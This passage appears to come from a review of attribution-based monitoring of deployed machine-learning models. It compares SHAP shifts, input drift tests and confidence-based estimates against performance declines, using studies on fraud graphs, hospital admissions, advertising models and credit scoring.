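Szandala and Raczkowski also used the Elliptic data set, a graph of real Bitcoin transactions, some labelled as licit or illicit. The model classified each transaction using the small network around it. For the first test, they shuffled the data to remove any change over time, then injected a change in two stages. They removed the most connected neighbour from a growing share of the networks, and later gave illicit transactions the feature values of licit ones, as a fraudster might to avoid detection.

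The mass channel raised an alarm during the first stage in all 15 runs. Performance fell detectably in 14 of them, a median of 27 steps after the alarm. Accuracy was the measure of harm here because coverage would have stayed high even if the model had become useless. The threshold for illicit transactions was so close to 1 that the conformal sets almost always included "illicit", whether or not that label was correct.

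The mass channel gave no false alarms in 15 control runs without injected change. The count of connections led by 32 steps but gave two false alarms. The difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance, since a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would give none in 15 runs about a fifth of the time.

The alarm responded to the missing neighbours, and the imitation came later because the experimenters scheduled it that way, so the result doesn't show that the monitor can predict imitation by fraudsters 27 steps ahead. A fraudster who copied licit transactions without first changing the network would skip the stage that triggered the alarm.

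The data also contain a real event, the shutdown of a darknet market at step 43. Szandala and Raczkowski kept the data in their original order, trained the model on steps 1 to 12 and monitored it from step 26. With a single threshold for all transactions, coverage of illicit transactions fell from 68% in the calibration period to 8% after the shutdown. Overall coverage rose from 90% to 93%, because illicit transactions are rare and the model did well on the rest. Neither attribution channel raised an alarm in any of the 15 runs, and neither did a monitor of the model's predicted classes.

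Szandala and Raczkowski attribute the miss to the sudden shutdown, which left no time for a gradual transition. This can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor also missed earlier harm. When they calibrated each class separately, coverage of illicit transactions collapsed in 14 of the 15 runs, a median of three steps before the shutdown.

Another study of the same data, *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), found that the share of illicit transactions fell from about 14% to under 2% after step 42, while the overall distribution of features showed no jump. It concludes that the main change was label shift. But pure label shift would not make coverage collapse among the remaining illicit transactions. Szandala and Raczkowski's other explanation, that the new illicit transactions looked different from the old ones, fits better. Such a change would barely affect the overall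 distribution of features when so few transactions were illicit.

The shutdown was the only naturally occurring harmful shift in Szandala and Raczkowski's study. They acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether their monitor can give early warning of gradual, naturally occurring harm in real graphs.

### Lead times on tabular data

A few recent studies of tabular data compare when attributions and performance change, but their evidence is weaker. In *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI*, Hemachandran and Vijay Anand (2026) divided network-intrusion data into ten windows and injected a sudden change at the fifth. They report that SHAP values shifted in the third window and accuracy fell in the fifth, which they call a two-window early warning.

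However, a shift in the third window can't be a response to a change injected in the fifth. Their system's accuracy also shows no clear decline starting in the fifth window, because it fell from each window to the next, from 99.73% in the first to 99.61% in the third and 99.47% in the fifth. They trained a new model for each window and used only one random seed, so the SHAP values could have shifted because the model had changed.

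*Neuro-Symbolic Fraud Detection* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fraud model that combines a neural network with explicit rules, and a monitor that compares changes in the model's feature contributions with their recent history. According to a summary on daily.dev, the monitor raised an alarm in all five runs with simulated concept drift, an average of 0.40 windows before the F1 score fell. The average would be 0.40 if the alarm came one window early in two runs and in the same window as the fall in the other three. The monitor missed covariate shift in all five runs, and when the share of fraud changed, its alarm came after the F1 score had fallen. If the model stayed fixed, the simulated concept drift must also have changed the inputs, because a label-free monitor can't detect a pure concept shift.

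*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud models through four time windows. The F1 score of the fixed models fell by 24% to 30%, and the fidelity of their explanations (how accurately they reflected what drove the models' decisions) declined at the same time. With only four windows, the study could not have detected a decline in fidelity that began less than one window before the fall in F1.

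Predicting failures directly is another way to get an early warning. *LEAD-Drift* (2026) trains several models to predict network failures, each a different length of time ahead, and estimates the time left before a failure based on which models raise an alarm. It uses SHAP only after an alarm, to show the operator which measurements caused the alarm.

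## What have attribution monitors found in real systems?

### Google's missing feature

The best-known case of an attribution monitor detecting a real failure comes from Google. In October 2019, a monitoring service alerted Claudiu Gruia, a software engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of users. One feature, which Taly and Sato call F1, had suddenly become less important to a model's predictions, and the model's accuracy had fallen sharply. After Gruia quickly retrained the model, features F4 and F6 became more important and made up for F1, and accuracy recovered.

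A separate team produced F1. An infrastructure migration had greatly reduced the feature's coverage, the share of examples for which it has a value. Lower coverage reduces global importance even if the model uses each value as before, as with the disappearing edges in Szandala and Raczkowski's graphs.

Retraining helped because F4 and F6 could substitute for F1. Without them, Gruia would probably have had to wait for the other team to restore F1.

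Taly and Sato don't give dates for the migration, the alert and the fall in accuracy, so the lead time is unknown. They write that retraining eliminated the drop in quality, which suggests that accuracy had already fallen and that the alert shortened the failure instead of preventing it. They also give no count of false alarms or missed failures.

A simpler monitor that counts missing values would probably have caught the same fault. *Drifter* (Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023) describes one at the advertising company Outbrain. It tracks each feature's coverage and number of distinct values, using less than a gigabyte of memory per deployment. When an important feature temporarily went missing, the gap was obvious in the coverage figures, and the effect on the model's quality became detectable after a slight delay. Škrlj and colleagues found that simple differences between two points in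 time were enough to understand the problem. Like Taly and Sato, they don't report how many alarms were false.

### Meta's advertising models

Meta usually uses attributions after another monitor has raised an alert. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy et al., 2024) describes advertising models that predict whether a user will engage with an item and keep learning from the results. A single corrupted feature can do lasting damage to such a model. If it makes the model overrate an item, the system shows that item more often, users ignore it, and the model trains on their responses.

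Meta compares the number of engagements its models predict with the number that occur. When the ratio moves too far from 1, engineers look for the cause as follows:

1. Take up to 10,000 predictions from the period of the anomaly and a similar sample from the same hour on the previous day.
2. Run both samples through a saved version of the model that has not trained on either.
3. Replace one feature at a time with a fixed default value and measure how much each prediction changes.
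4. Calculate each feature's importance by multiplying the median size of its non-zero effects by the share of examples in which it has any effect.
5. Rank the features by how much their importance has changed, and give the top 30 to an expert.

Computing these attributions takes about 20 million model evaluations for a model with 1,000 features, even though they are not Shapley values. Vishnampet and colleagues compared them with a method that needs less computation, which ranks features by how much their correlation with the prediction has changed. They tested both methods on ten simulated corruptions and one based on a real incident. The table shows five of the cases and the totals.

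| Corruption | Features corrupted | Change in average prediction | Found by attributions | Found by correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values cubed | 1 | −7.28% | 1 | 0 |
| Random features missing from half the examples | 3 | −5.23% | 1 | 3 |
| Two important and two unimportant features missing | 4 | −8.01% | 2 | 0 |
| Latest half of a list of IDs removed | 1 | −0.02% | 1 | 0 |
| Real incident: two embeddings corrupted | 2 | −8.81% | 2 | Not tested |
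| **All 11 cases** | **22** | | **15 (68%)** | **7 of 20 (35%)** |

Attribution monitoring detected at least one corrupted feature in every case. It tended to miss unimportant features that failed together with important ones, but this may not matter much, because the average prediction changed by only 0.12% when a feature in the less important half lost all its values. Giving less weight to unimportant features is also the main advantage of attributions over a coverage monitor, which would treat the loss of one like the loss of F1.

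In the real incident, a fault in encoding another model's output made two embeddings about 30,000 times too large. Their importance rose from 0.003 and 0.008 to 0.63 and 1.18, making them the two top-ranked features. An operator who monitored only the most important features would have missed them, because neither had mattered much before. A check on the range of input values would have caught them easily. Meta's engineers also added a step to the model that rescales such values.

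Vishnampet and colleagues then tried using attribution shifts as the alarm, comparing a moving window of recent predictions with an earlier one. They report low precision but don't give a figure. Many alerts did not come from a corrupted feature, because changes in the labels and in the relation between inputs and outcomes were hard to separate from feature faults. Some of these alerts may have pointed to real problems of a different kind, but Meta kept the continuous calculations mainly to speed up investigations. The result is discouraging, and it is rare evidence from a production system about how often an attribution alarm is wrong.

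An account of HawkEye, Meta's internal debugging tool, describes the same order of events. Investigations typically start with an alert about a product metric, a model or a feature, and changes in feature importance then help engineers narrow down the cause. Meta (2023) reports that this made tracing a problem to its features several orders of magnitude faster. Meta (2024) later reported that better interpretability tools halved the time needed to find the root cause of a prediction problem. The two figures may refer to different stages of the work, and neither post gives the number of false alarms or misses.

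When outcomes arrive quickly, retraining can sometimes correct a model without an attribution alarm. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes an Instagram system that chooses how to respond to suspected bots and retrains daily. A bug left some users stuck in an identity check. The resulting complaints and lost activity changed the model's coefficients, and the system stopped using the check two days after the bug appeared.

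### An emergency department during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) measured both attributions and performance in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, though only in retrospect. They used records of 82,402 visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital between April 2019 and April 2020. They trained gradient-boosted trees on the first 40,309 visits to predict whether the hospital would admit a patient, then applied the fixed model to 37,367 visits before the first national lockdown and 4,726 after it began.

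For each visit, they divided each feature's absolute SHAP value by the total for all features, then averaged these shares by week. Without this normalization, the importance of most features would have risen simply because the hospital was admitting a larger proportion of patients.

Three features gained the most importance during the pandemic: respiration rate, the way the patient arrived, and a code that adds detail to the patient's complaint. The complaint itself became less important. The hospital's records had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff often entered a vague complaint such as "unwell adult". Fewer patients walked in, and staff recorded vital signs for a larger share of those who came.

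The model's AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.826. Most of the extra errors were false alarms, in which the model predicted admission for patients who went home. Average precision, another performance measure, rose only because admissions had become more common.

The importance of respiration rate was already rising in March 2020, while the weekly AUC showed no statistically detectable decline in the first few weeks of that month. Duckworth and colleagues therefore suggest that tracking SHAP values could prompt retraining before performance drops significantly. But the weekly AUC is too noisy to show which changed first. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC is about ±0.012 over the whole lockdown period and would be about ±0.025 for a week with 1,000 patients. That is nearly as large as the entire decline, so a drop that began in early March could have gone undetected.

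The study also had no alarm threshold, and Duckworth and colleagues chose which features to plot after seeing which had changed most. The importance of respiration rate had also risen in December 2019, perhaps because of seasonal flu, while the model's performance stayed stable. A threshold low enough to catch the rise in March might also have set off an alarm in December. That alarm could have been a useful sign of local respiratory illness, but it would have been a false alarm about model degradation.

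Simple counts of walk-ins, total visits and recorded vital signs also changed sharply at the start of the pandemic. A hospital usually learns within a day whether it has admitted a patient, so it could have tracked the model's accuracy directly.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can miss other kinds of decline. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. They tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. The AUC averaged 0.875, slightly above its original 0.860, but the average error in the model's daily bed predictions rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

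Williams and colleagues monitored the inputs instead of the attributions, using the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category or range between two periods. The PSI for patients' complaints exceeded 0.25, the conventional threshold for a large change, in all but one quarter, so an alarm set at that threshold could not show when the model got worse. The model performed worst in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19.

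Other medical studies are less useful for judging whether attributions give early warning. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* tracks SHAP importance by month, but computes it by cross-validation within each month, which requires that month's outcomes. *An investigation into the impact of temporality on COVID-19 infection and mortality* used Brazilian data from 2020 to 2022 and found that the most important features for predicting infection varied from year to year. Accuracy probably also fell when the training and test data came from different years, but a comparison of whole years can't show whether feature importance or accuracy changed first.

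### Credit and card fraud

In one recent test on real card transactions, performance fell sharply while a summary of the attributions barely changed. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* applied a fixed isolation forest, which looks for unusual transactions without learning from fraud labels, to four successive periods. The area under the model's precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events such as fraud, fell by 46% between the first period and the last. The five most important features' share of the total attribution fell only from 18% to 17%.

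Fraud also became rarer, which lowers this performance measure, but the fraud rate fell by only 13%, so this probably explains only part of the decline. The attribution summary would not have changed if five different features had taken the top places with the same total share, so comparing individual features might have revealed more.

Between 54% and 70% of the input features had changed significantly in each period, including the first. A random forest trained on fraud labels showed no significant fall in AUC over the same periods. Tests of the inputs would therefore have raised the same alarm for a model that was deteriorating as for one that apparently wasn't.

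Averages over all transactions can also hide changes in the few that matter most. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* compared a fixed model's attributions from month to month. The average distance was 0.057 for fraudulent transactions and 0.012 for all transactions. However, the data were synthetic, and part of the difference is probably due to sample size. For all transactions, the distance fell from 0.017 to 0.009 as the monthly sample grew from 1,000 to 5,000. If this trend holds for smaller samples, a sample of 400, roughly the number of frauds in a typical month, would give a distance of about 0.027 from noise alone.

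An operator can't identify fraud before the labels arrive, but can monitor the 1% of transactions with the highest scores. The distance for these transactions was 0.043.

In credit scoring, whether a monitor raises an alarm can depend on which measure it uses to compare attributions. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) compared SHAP importance across years using three measures. Cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest values, stayed between 0.991 and 0.998, where 1 means identical proportions, so it showed almost no change. Kendall's tau, which compares rankings, was between 0.758 and 0.912, so 4% to 12% of feature pairs had switched order, which might have led an operator to investigate. The overlap between the sets of ten most important features was between 0.818 and 1, so at most one of the ten had been replaced.

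*CredWise* (2026) found that the ranking of features in a credit-risk model was almost identical in 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996. Over the same period, the PSI for borrowers' use of their revolving credit reached 0.33. The stable ranking suggests that the model was still using its features in much the same way, but it is not evidence that the predictions were still accurate.

### Which cases become public

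Companies have more reason to publish their successes than to publish alarms that their engineers ignored. Google published its account less than three weeks after adding attribution monitoring to Vertex AI, and the account ends by encouraging readers to use the service. Failures that trigger no alarm are even less likely to become public, because a company may never discover them.

Accurate reports of a monitor's successes can be misleading, because even a useless monitor will have some if it runs on enough models. Suppose a company has 1,000 models, each with a 1% chance of failing in any week, and a monitor that raises an alarm for each model at random in 2% of weeks. In a year there would be about 520 failures and 1,040 alarms, and about ten of the alarms would coincide with a failure by chance.

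In Google's case, the loss of coverage explains both the fall in attribution and the fall in accuracy, so the two probably didn't coincide by chance. The case is good evidence that an attribution monitor can catch a serious fault, but we can't tell from it how often monitors do. Measuring that would require a record of every alarm and every known failure over a fixed period, including failures engineers found by other means.

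Retrospective studies have a similar problem when researchers choose a period because they already know that something dramatic happened in it, as Duckworth and colleagues did with the start of a pandemic. To estimate how often a monitor would raise false alarms in a hospital, researchers would also need to run it through several ordinary years with a threshold fixed in advance.

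## How often do attribution monitors miss a decline or raise a false alarm?

Companies rarely publish complete records of their alarms and failures, so the best counts of misses and false alarms come from experiments in which researchers change the data themselves and know the outcomes. Zafar and colleagues tested 22 combinations of data, model and change. They trained random forests and XGBoost, a popular version of gradient-boosted trees, on five data sets and compared each model's most important features before and after the data changed.

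### Declines that left the top features unchanged

Zafar and colleagues added two kinds of noise to the test data. Their "Gaussian noise" adds a random amount to each numerical value. Their "uniform noise" multiplies each value by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5, then shifts it up or down far enough to make the model substantially worse. They also studied one natural change, training models on US household spending data from 2017 to 2019 and testing them on data from 2020, when COVID-19 had altered people's spending.

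They ranked the features by global importance, calculated with TreeSHAP, and checked whether the top three, five and ten were still the same features in the same order. The table shows six of the cases, with AUC in percent.

| Data and change | Model | AUC before and after | Most important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Gaussian noise | Random forest | 94.7 → 84.6 | Top five unchanged |
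| Spending, uniform noise | XGBoost | 85.4 → 79.5 | Top five unchanged |
| Spending, 2020 | Random forest | 85.9 → 84.5 | Top five unchanged |
| Spending, 2020 | XGBoost | 85.6 → 82.9 | One of the top five replaced |
| Crime, uniform noise | Random forest | 90.2 → 81.1 | Two of the top three replaced |
| Spending, Gaussian noise | Random forest | 87.0 → 87.0 | Top five unchanged |

A monitor of the top five features would have caught the decline on the crime data but missed the random forest's ten-point loss on the synthetic data and XGBoost's six-point loss on the spending data. Zafar and colleagues conclude that attributions can look stable while a model fails, so operators shouldn't rely on them alone.

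Their full results are more favorable to attributions than this conclusion suggests. The AUC fell by more than 2.6 points in 11 of the 22 cases and by less than 1.4 points in the other 11. The table below shows how often different alarm rules would have raised an alarm in each group.

| Alarm rule | Alarms in 11 cases with a clear decline | Alarms in 11 cases with little or no decline |
|---|---|---|
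| Different features in the top five | 7 | 0 |
| Different features or order in the top five | 9 | 4 |
| Different features in the top ten | 10 | 0 |
| Different features or order in the top ten | 11 | 8 |
| Zafar and colleagues' combined system | 11 | 11 |

An operator who ignored the order and watched only which features were in the top ten would have caught 10 of the 11 declines with no false alarms. The one miss was XGBoost in 2020, which was also the only clear decline with a natural cause. Two of the reported values for the top five can't occur with five features, so the counts in those rows may be slightly wrong.

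This rule would probably do worse in practice, because one can tell it is the best only after seeing the results. Zafar and colleagues also made the task easier by scaling the uniform noise to harm the models, so the largest changes in the data were mostly harmful. Their experiment contains few large but harmless changes, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

Like Amazon's NDCG score, rankings also miss changes in the size of attributions that don't alter their order. Zafar and colleagues report the ranks but not the sizes for the two clear misses, so a monitor that compared sizes or whole distributions might have caught them.

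In other cases, the model's performance did not decline. Gaussian noise left the random forest's AUC on the spending data at 87.0, and the attributions stayed stable too. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure to detect covariate shift, but a monitor of model degradation should not raise an alarm when performance is unchanged.

It's also doubtful that the noise caused a pure covariate shift. It made the recorded inputs less accurate but left the outcomes unchanged, so the relation between them changed. The noise experiments therefore resemble faulty sensors or data feeds more than a change in the population.

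The combined system raises an alarm if any of its four monitors detects a change. The monitors are TreeSHAP, a two-sample classifier on the inputs, an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence, and a surrogate, a single decision tree trained to imitate the model. The surrogate's top five features or their order changed in all 22 cases, even when the AUC didn't, so the combined system always raised an alarm. Zafar and colleagues never tested it on unchanged data, so its false alarm rate is unknown. They acknowledge that they focused on catching declines and that their approach could cause alert fatigue.

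### Harm to one group

Stable attribution rankings can hide harm to people. Zafar and colleagues tested a random forest that predicted whether US defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend. When they changed the age and race features, the false positive rate (the share of people who did not reoffend but were predicted to) rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the privileged group. The top attributions stayed largely the same, and age was not in the top five before or after the change.

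A simple monitor of predictions could have caught this without labels. Accuracy in the protected group fell by only four points, so the model must also have correctly identified many more of the people who did reoffend. If half the group reoffended, the share predicted to reoffend rose from about 52% to 80%. The sum of the signed attributions must have risen too, but the ranking did not show the increase because it uses only absolute sizes.

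### Alarms when nothing has changed

Two random samples from the same population always differ a little, so any monitor will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Suppose an operator tests 50 independent features every week at the 1% level, which means that each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

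so the operator would see false alarms in about 20 weeks of the year.

Attributions are rarely independent, because a change in one feature can alter the attributions of others. False alarms still average one every two weeks, but they tend to arrive in clusters. The operator gets them in fewer weeks and sees several features trigger alarms at once, which can look like convincing evidence of a real problem.

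The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each of the 50 features at the 0.02% level reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 1% a week, or 41% over a year. But a feature must then differ by 3.7 standard errors instead of 2.6 to trigger an alarm, so the monitor needs roughly twice as much data to detect the same shift.

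Repeating a test over time increases the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many features does. In simulations from *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), a t-test not corrected for repetition far exceeded its intended false alarm rate of 5%, while a corrected version exceeded it only slightly.

Some monitors use a fixed threshold instead of a significance test, and these can raise many false alarms on small samples. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no shift. With a common threshold of 0.2 for the population stability index (PSI), the monitor raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 cases, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. With ten equally full bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/*n* for a sample of *n* cases, which is 0.18 for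 50 cases, close to the threshold, and 0.045 for 200.

Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms from other tests, but the detailed results are the same with and without it.

*Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) tested input monitors on eight data sets and found that PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave too many false positives to be useful for detecting a loss of performance. Small samples may partly explain this result, since the tests used windows of 50 cases, the size at which Singh's PSI monitor raised an alarm every day.

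In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a monitor of 22 input features sometimes raised an alarm before any drift had begun. The simulated drift weakened the link between one feature and the outcome without changing the inputs. The alarms were unrelated to the size of the drift.

Large samples cause the opposite problem, because they make even trivial shifts statistically significant. Suppose a feature's average attribution moves by one hundredth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 predictions in each set, the standard error of the difference is 0.045 standard deviations, and the test doesn't detect the shift. With a million, it is 0.0014, so the same shift is seven standard errors and has a p-value of about 10⁻¹².

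A stricter significance level helps little here, because the shift is real and a larger sample would make it significant again. Naveed and colleagues list excessive sensitivity at production scale among the open problems in monitoring. They found 19 sources that report difficulty balancing trade-offs, such as missed failures against false alarms, but only nine that address it. One solution is to test whether a change exceeds a tolerance that the operator must choose, instead of testing for any change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* applies this test to accuracy and confidence.

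### Setting thresholds on harmless periods

An operator can choose the tolerance by running the monitor on past weeks for which labels later confirmed that performance had held up. One way to do this for attributions is as follows:

1. For each harmless week, measure how far each feature's global importance was from its reference value.
2. Divide each difference by the amount that feature usually varies, and keep only the largest result for the week.
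3. Set the threshold at the highest of these weekly numbers, and raise an alarm when a new week exceeds it.

With 19 harmless weeks, a new week of the same kind is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is the highest and raises a false alarm is 5%. With 99 harmless weeks, the chance would be 1%. These rates hold for any number of features, correlated or not, because each weekly number combines all of them. The threshold also accounts for sample size and random error in the SHAP estimates.

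The calculation relies on the new week resembling the old ones. If the 19 weeks run from March to July, Christmas shopping could easily trigger an alarm. If labels take three months to arrive, an operator will need about seven months in total to collect 19 confirmed weeks.

A quicker method is to draw many random batches from the reference data, as Nguyen, Shui and colleagues did in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025). Their monitor measures how often slightly altered versions of a model disagree with its predictions, and raises an alarm when disagreement is higher than in most of the reference batches. They tested it on a model trained on data from before 2018 to predict deaths in hospital. The model's performance barely changed in later years, and the monitor gave few false alarms.

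When the model got worse on heart disease data from different hospitals, the monitor detected the decline in 38% of tests with batches of ten patients and 69% with batches of 50. The results varied widely between runs. A well-calibrated threshold can limit false alarms, but a small batch may contain too little evidence for the monitor to detect a decline.

Random batches from the reference data also lack the harmless changes that occur in real life. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *When to Trust a PFN*, which compares label-free monitors on 14 data sets, using models that learn a new task from labelled examples supplied along with the input. They set each monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms on unshifted data, then tested the monitors on real shifts. They called a shift harmless if accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 points.

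The monitor GAIA-z looks for abnormal attributions, which it calculates from the model's gradients rather than as Shapley values. The table shows averages for GAIA-z and three other monitors over the seven data sets that have GAIA-z results. CALD, the paper's own method, briefly retrains part of the model to contradict the model's predictions on live data, which is easier when the data are unfamiliar.

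| Monitor | False alarms on five harmless shifts | Detections on two harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between distributions (MMD) | 100% | 100% |
| Attributions (GAIA-z) | 77% | 50% |
| Model confidence | 66% | 87% |
| CALD, with the TabICL model | 56% | 86% |

When the data changed harmlessly, all four monitors had false alarm rates far above 5%. The distance measure caught both harmful shifts only because it raised an alarm for everything. The attribution monitor did worse than plain model confidence in both columns. The detection rates are rough because they rest on only two harmful shifts, and a monitor based on SHAP might do better. But the false alarms show that operators need to calibrate on real harmless periods, not only on random batches of old data.

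### Estimating performance from confidence

Under some conditions, a model's confidence can show how much worse the model has become, which attributions and inputs can't. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) describes confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). The method requires calibrated scores, which means, for example, that if loans have a default score of 0.7, 70% of them default.

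Suppose a lender's model flags 100 of 1,000 loans as likely to default. If each flagged loan has a score of 0.9, about 90 of them should default and ten should not. If each of the other 900 has a score of 0.02, about 18 of those should also default. The lender can use these numbers to estimate the model's performance before any of the loans mature.

| | Ordinary month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
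| Score of each of 100 flagged loans | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Score of each of 900 other loans | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Expected defaults among flagged loans | 90 | 70 |
| Expected defaults among other loans | 18 | 45 |
| Estimated accuracy | 97.2% | 92.5% |
| Estimated precision (share of flagged loans that default) | 90% | 70% |
| Estimated recall (share of defaults that the model flags) | 83% | 61% |

Kivimäki and colleagues also calculate a range of likely values for the precision. In the later month, the number of defaults among the flagged loans has a standard deviation of about 4.6, so the lender could expect an actual precision between about 61% and 79%.

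The estimate depends on the model's calibration, which a shift can destroy. In the earlier example of the symptom and the illness, the number of patients with the symptom fell from 600 to 360. A calibrated model's confidence would be 75% for those with the symptom and 87.5% for the rest, so CBPE would estimate an accuracy of 83%. That is correct under covariate shift, but under label shift the true accuracy is 72%. Solozobov points out that CBPE also misses a pure concept shift, since the model's confidence can stay high for predictions that are now wrong.

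Covariate shift can break the calibration too. Suppose 10% of salaried applicants with a score of 0.2 default, compared with 30% of self-employed applicants with the same score. The score is right on average if the two groups are equally common, but too low if most new applicants are self-employed.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this by giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the live data and then recalibrating the scores. They tested this method, PAPE, on 959 combinations of model and US census data, estimating accuracy for every 2,000 cases. They divided each error by the amount that accuracy normally varies between samples of that size. The average error was 1.62 when they assumed that accuracy had not changed, 1.08 with CBPE and 0.97 with PAPE. Assuming no change would have given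 an error of about 0.8 if accuracy had varied only by chance, so both methods removed most of the avoidable error. Several of the researchers work at NannyML, which develops monitoring software.

These results on real changes over time are encouraging, but results on other data have been worse. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested several confidence-based methods on chest X-rays. The methods' accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on data from the same source and five points on data from other sources. When a misleading visual mark became less reliable, the estimates fell along with performance but stayed too high. All the methods worked poorly when the disease became more or less common.

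The best method also depends on the data. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring (Abstract Reprint)*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that averaging the model's confidence often estimated accuracy better than more complex methods did, but that the ranking of methods varied greatly from case to case.

### Combining monitors

Adding monitors helps most when they detect different things. An input monitor can detect a change in a feature that the model ignores, as in Taly and Sato's XOR example. A confidence-based estimate can indicate whether a shift is likely to matter. In Zafar and colleagues' experiments, this estimate stayed stable when noise barely changed the AUC on the spending data, and raised an alarm when the random forest lost nine points on the crime data.

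How an operator combines alarms matters as much as which monitors they choose. Suppose three independent monitors each catch 60% of declines and give false alarms in 5% of normal weeks.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Declines caught | False alarms in normal weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Any one monitor | 94% | 14% |
| At least two monitors | 65% | 0.7% |
| All three monitors | 22% | 0.01% |

Zafar and colleagues' system raises an alarm if any one monitor does, and it raised one in all 22 cases, whether or not the model had got worse. In the table, requiring two monitors to agree catches slightly more declines than a single monitor and gives far fewer false alarms. Requiring agreement helps less with real monitors, because they use the same inputs and often fail together. For example, input, attribution and confidence monitors all miss a pure concept shift.

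Labels for a small random sample of live cases can reveal what the other monitors miss, including concept shift. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that estimates performance without labels and requests a few only when its uncertainty passes a threshold. This reduces labeling when conditions are stable, but a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged may not raise the uncertainty, so an operator should also label some cases on a fixed schedule.

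With labels, an operator can also test for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's average loss has risen too far above its normal level, while controlling the false alarm rate. Under this test, even a large shift isn't a reason for an alarm if it is harmless.

Labelling a random sample is much less useful when the outcome is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 400 will usually contain no fraud, so the bank can't use it to estimate how much fraud the model misses. Labelling 400 of the payments that the model flags would give a good estimate of its precision, but the bank would still need to check some unflagged payments to find missed fraud, starting with those scoring just below the threshold.

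## How reliable are the attribution values themselves?

An attribution can change for reasons unrelated to the live data or the model's accuracy. Its value may depend on random sampling, the reference data and the attribution method. Retraining can also change it, even if the new model is just as accurate. An operator needs to know how large these effects are before treating a shift as a warning.

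### Random error in SHAP values

TreeSHAP's values are exact, but KernelSHAP's are estimates based on randomly chosen feature subsets and usually a random sample of the reference data. *Shapley Values* (2025) found in an example that the error from sampling subsets shrinks with the square root of the number of subsets, so halving the error takes four times as many subsets.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran KernelSHAP five times on the same model and inputs, with a new sample of 100 reference rows each time. For a neural network trained on loan data, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller data sets, it differed in 4.4% and 5.9%. The sizes of the attributions changed little, but small changes can reorder attributions that are nearly equal. On the loan data, the three most important features differed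 in 49% of comparisons with 100 reference rows and in 19% with 1,600.

Errors like these largely cancel when a monitor averages over thousands of predictions, but not if every prediction uses the same reference rows, because the errors are then not independent. In a linear model, for example, every attribution depends on the average of those rows, which has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations with 100 rows. If an operator draws one set of 100 rows for the reference attributions and another for the live ones, all the live attributions will typically shift by about 0.14 standard deviations relative to the reference attributions. With 10,000 reference and 10,000 live predictions, that shift is ten times the standard error of the comparison, so a test on signed attributions would almost certainly raise an alarm.

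Global importance is much less sensitive. If a feature is normally distributed, moving all its attributions by 0.1 standard deviations raises their average absolute value by only 0.5%. This is consistent with *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a materials study in which global importance was nearly the same with 50 reference rows as with 200. *φ-Table* (2025) also found stable rankings when it averaged over as few as 50 explained examples.

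The remedy is to save the reference rows and use them for both sets of attributions. Supplying a large reference set is not enough, because some explainers in the SHAP library then pick 100 of its rows at random, as *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) points out.

### Changes to the reference data

Some operators summarise the reference data with k-means, which groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree closely but changed the attributions. For a decision tree on the loan data, the top three features differed from those computed with the full reference data in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for random samples of 100 rows. Switching between k-means summaries and random samples is therefore likely to cause a large shift in the attributions.

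According to *RelShap* (2026), switching between two reference sets with the same distribution makes a negligible difference to the attribution values, but the choice matters when the distributions differ.

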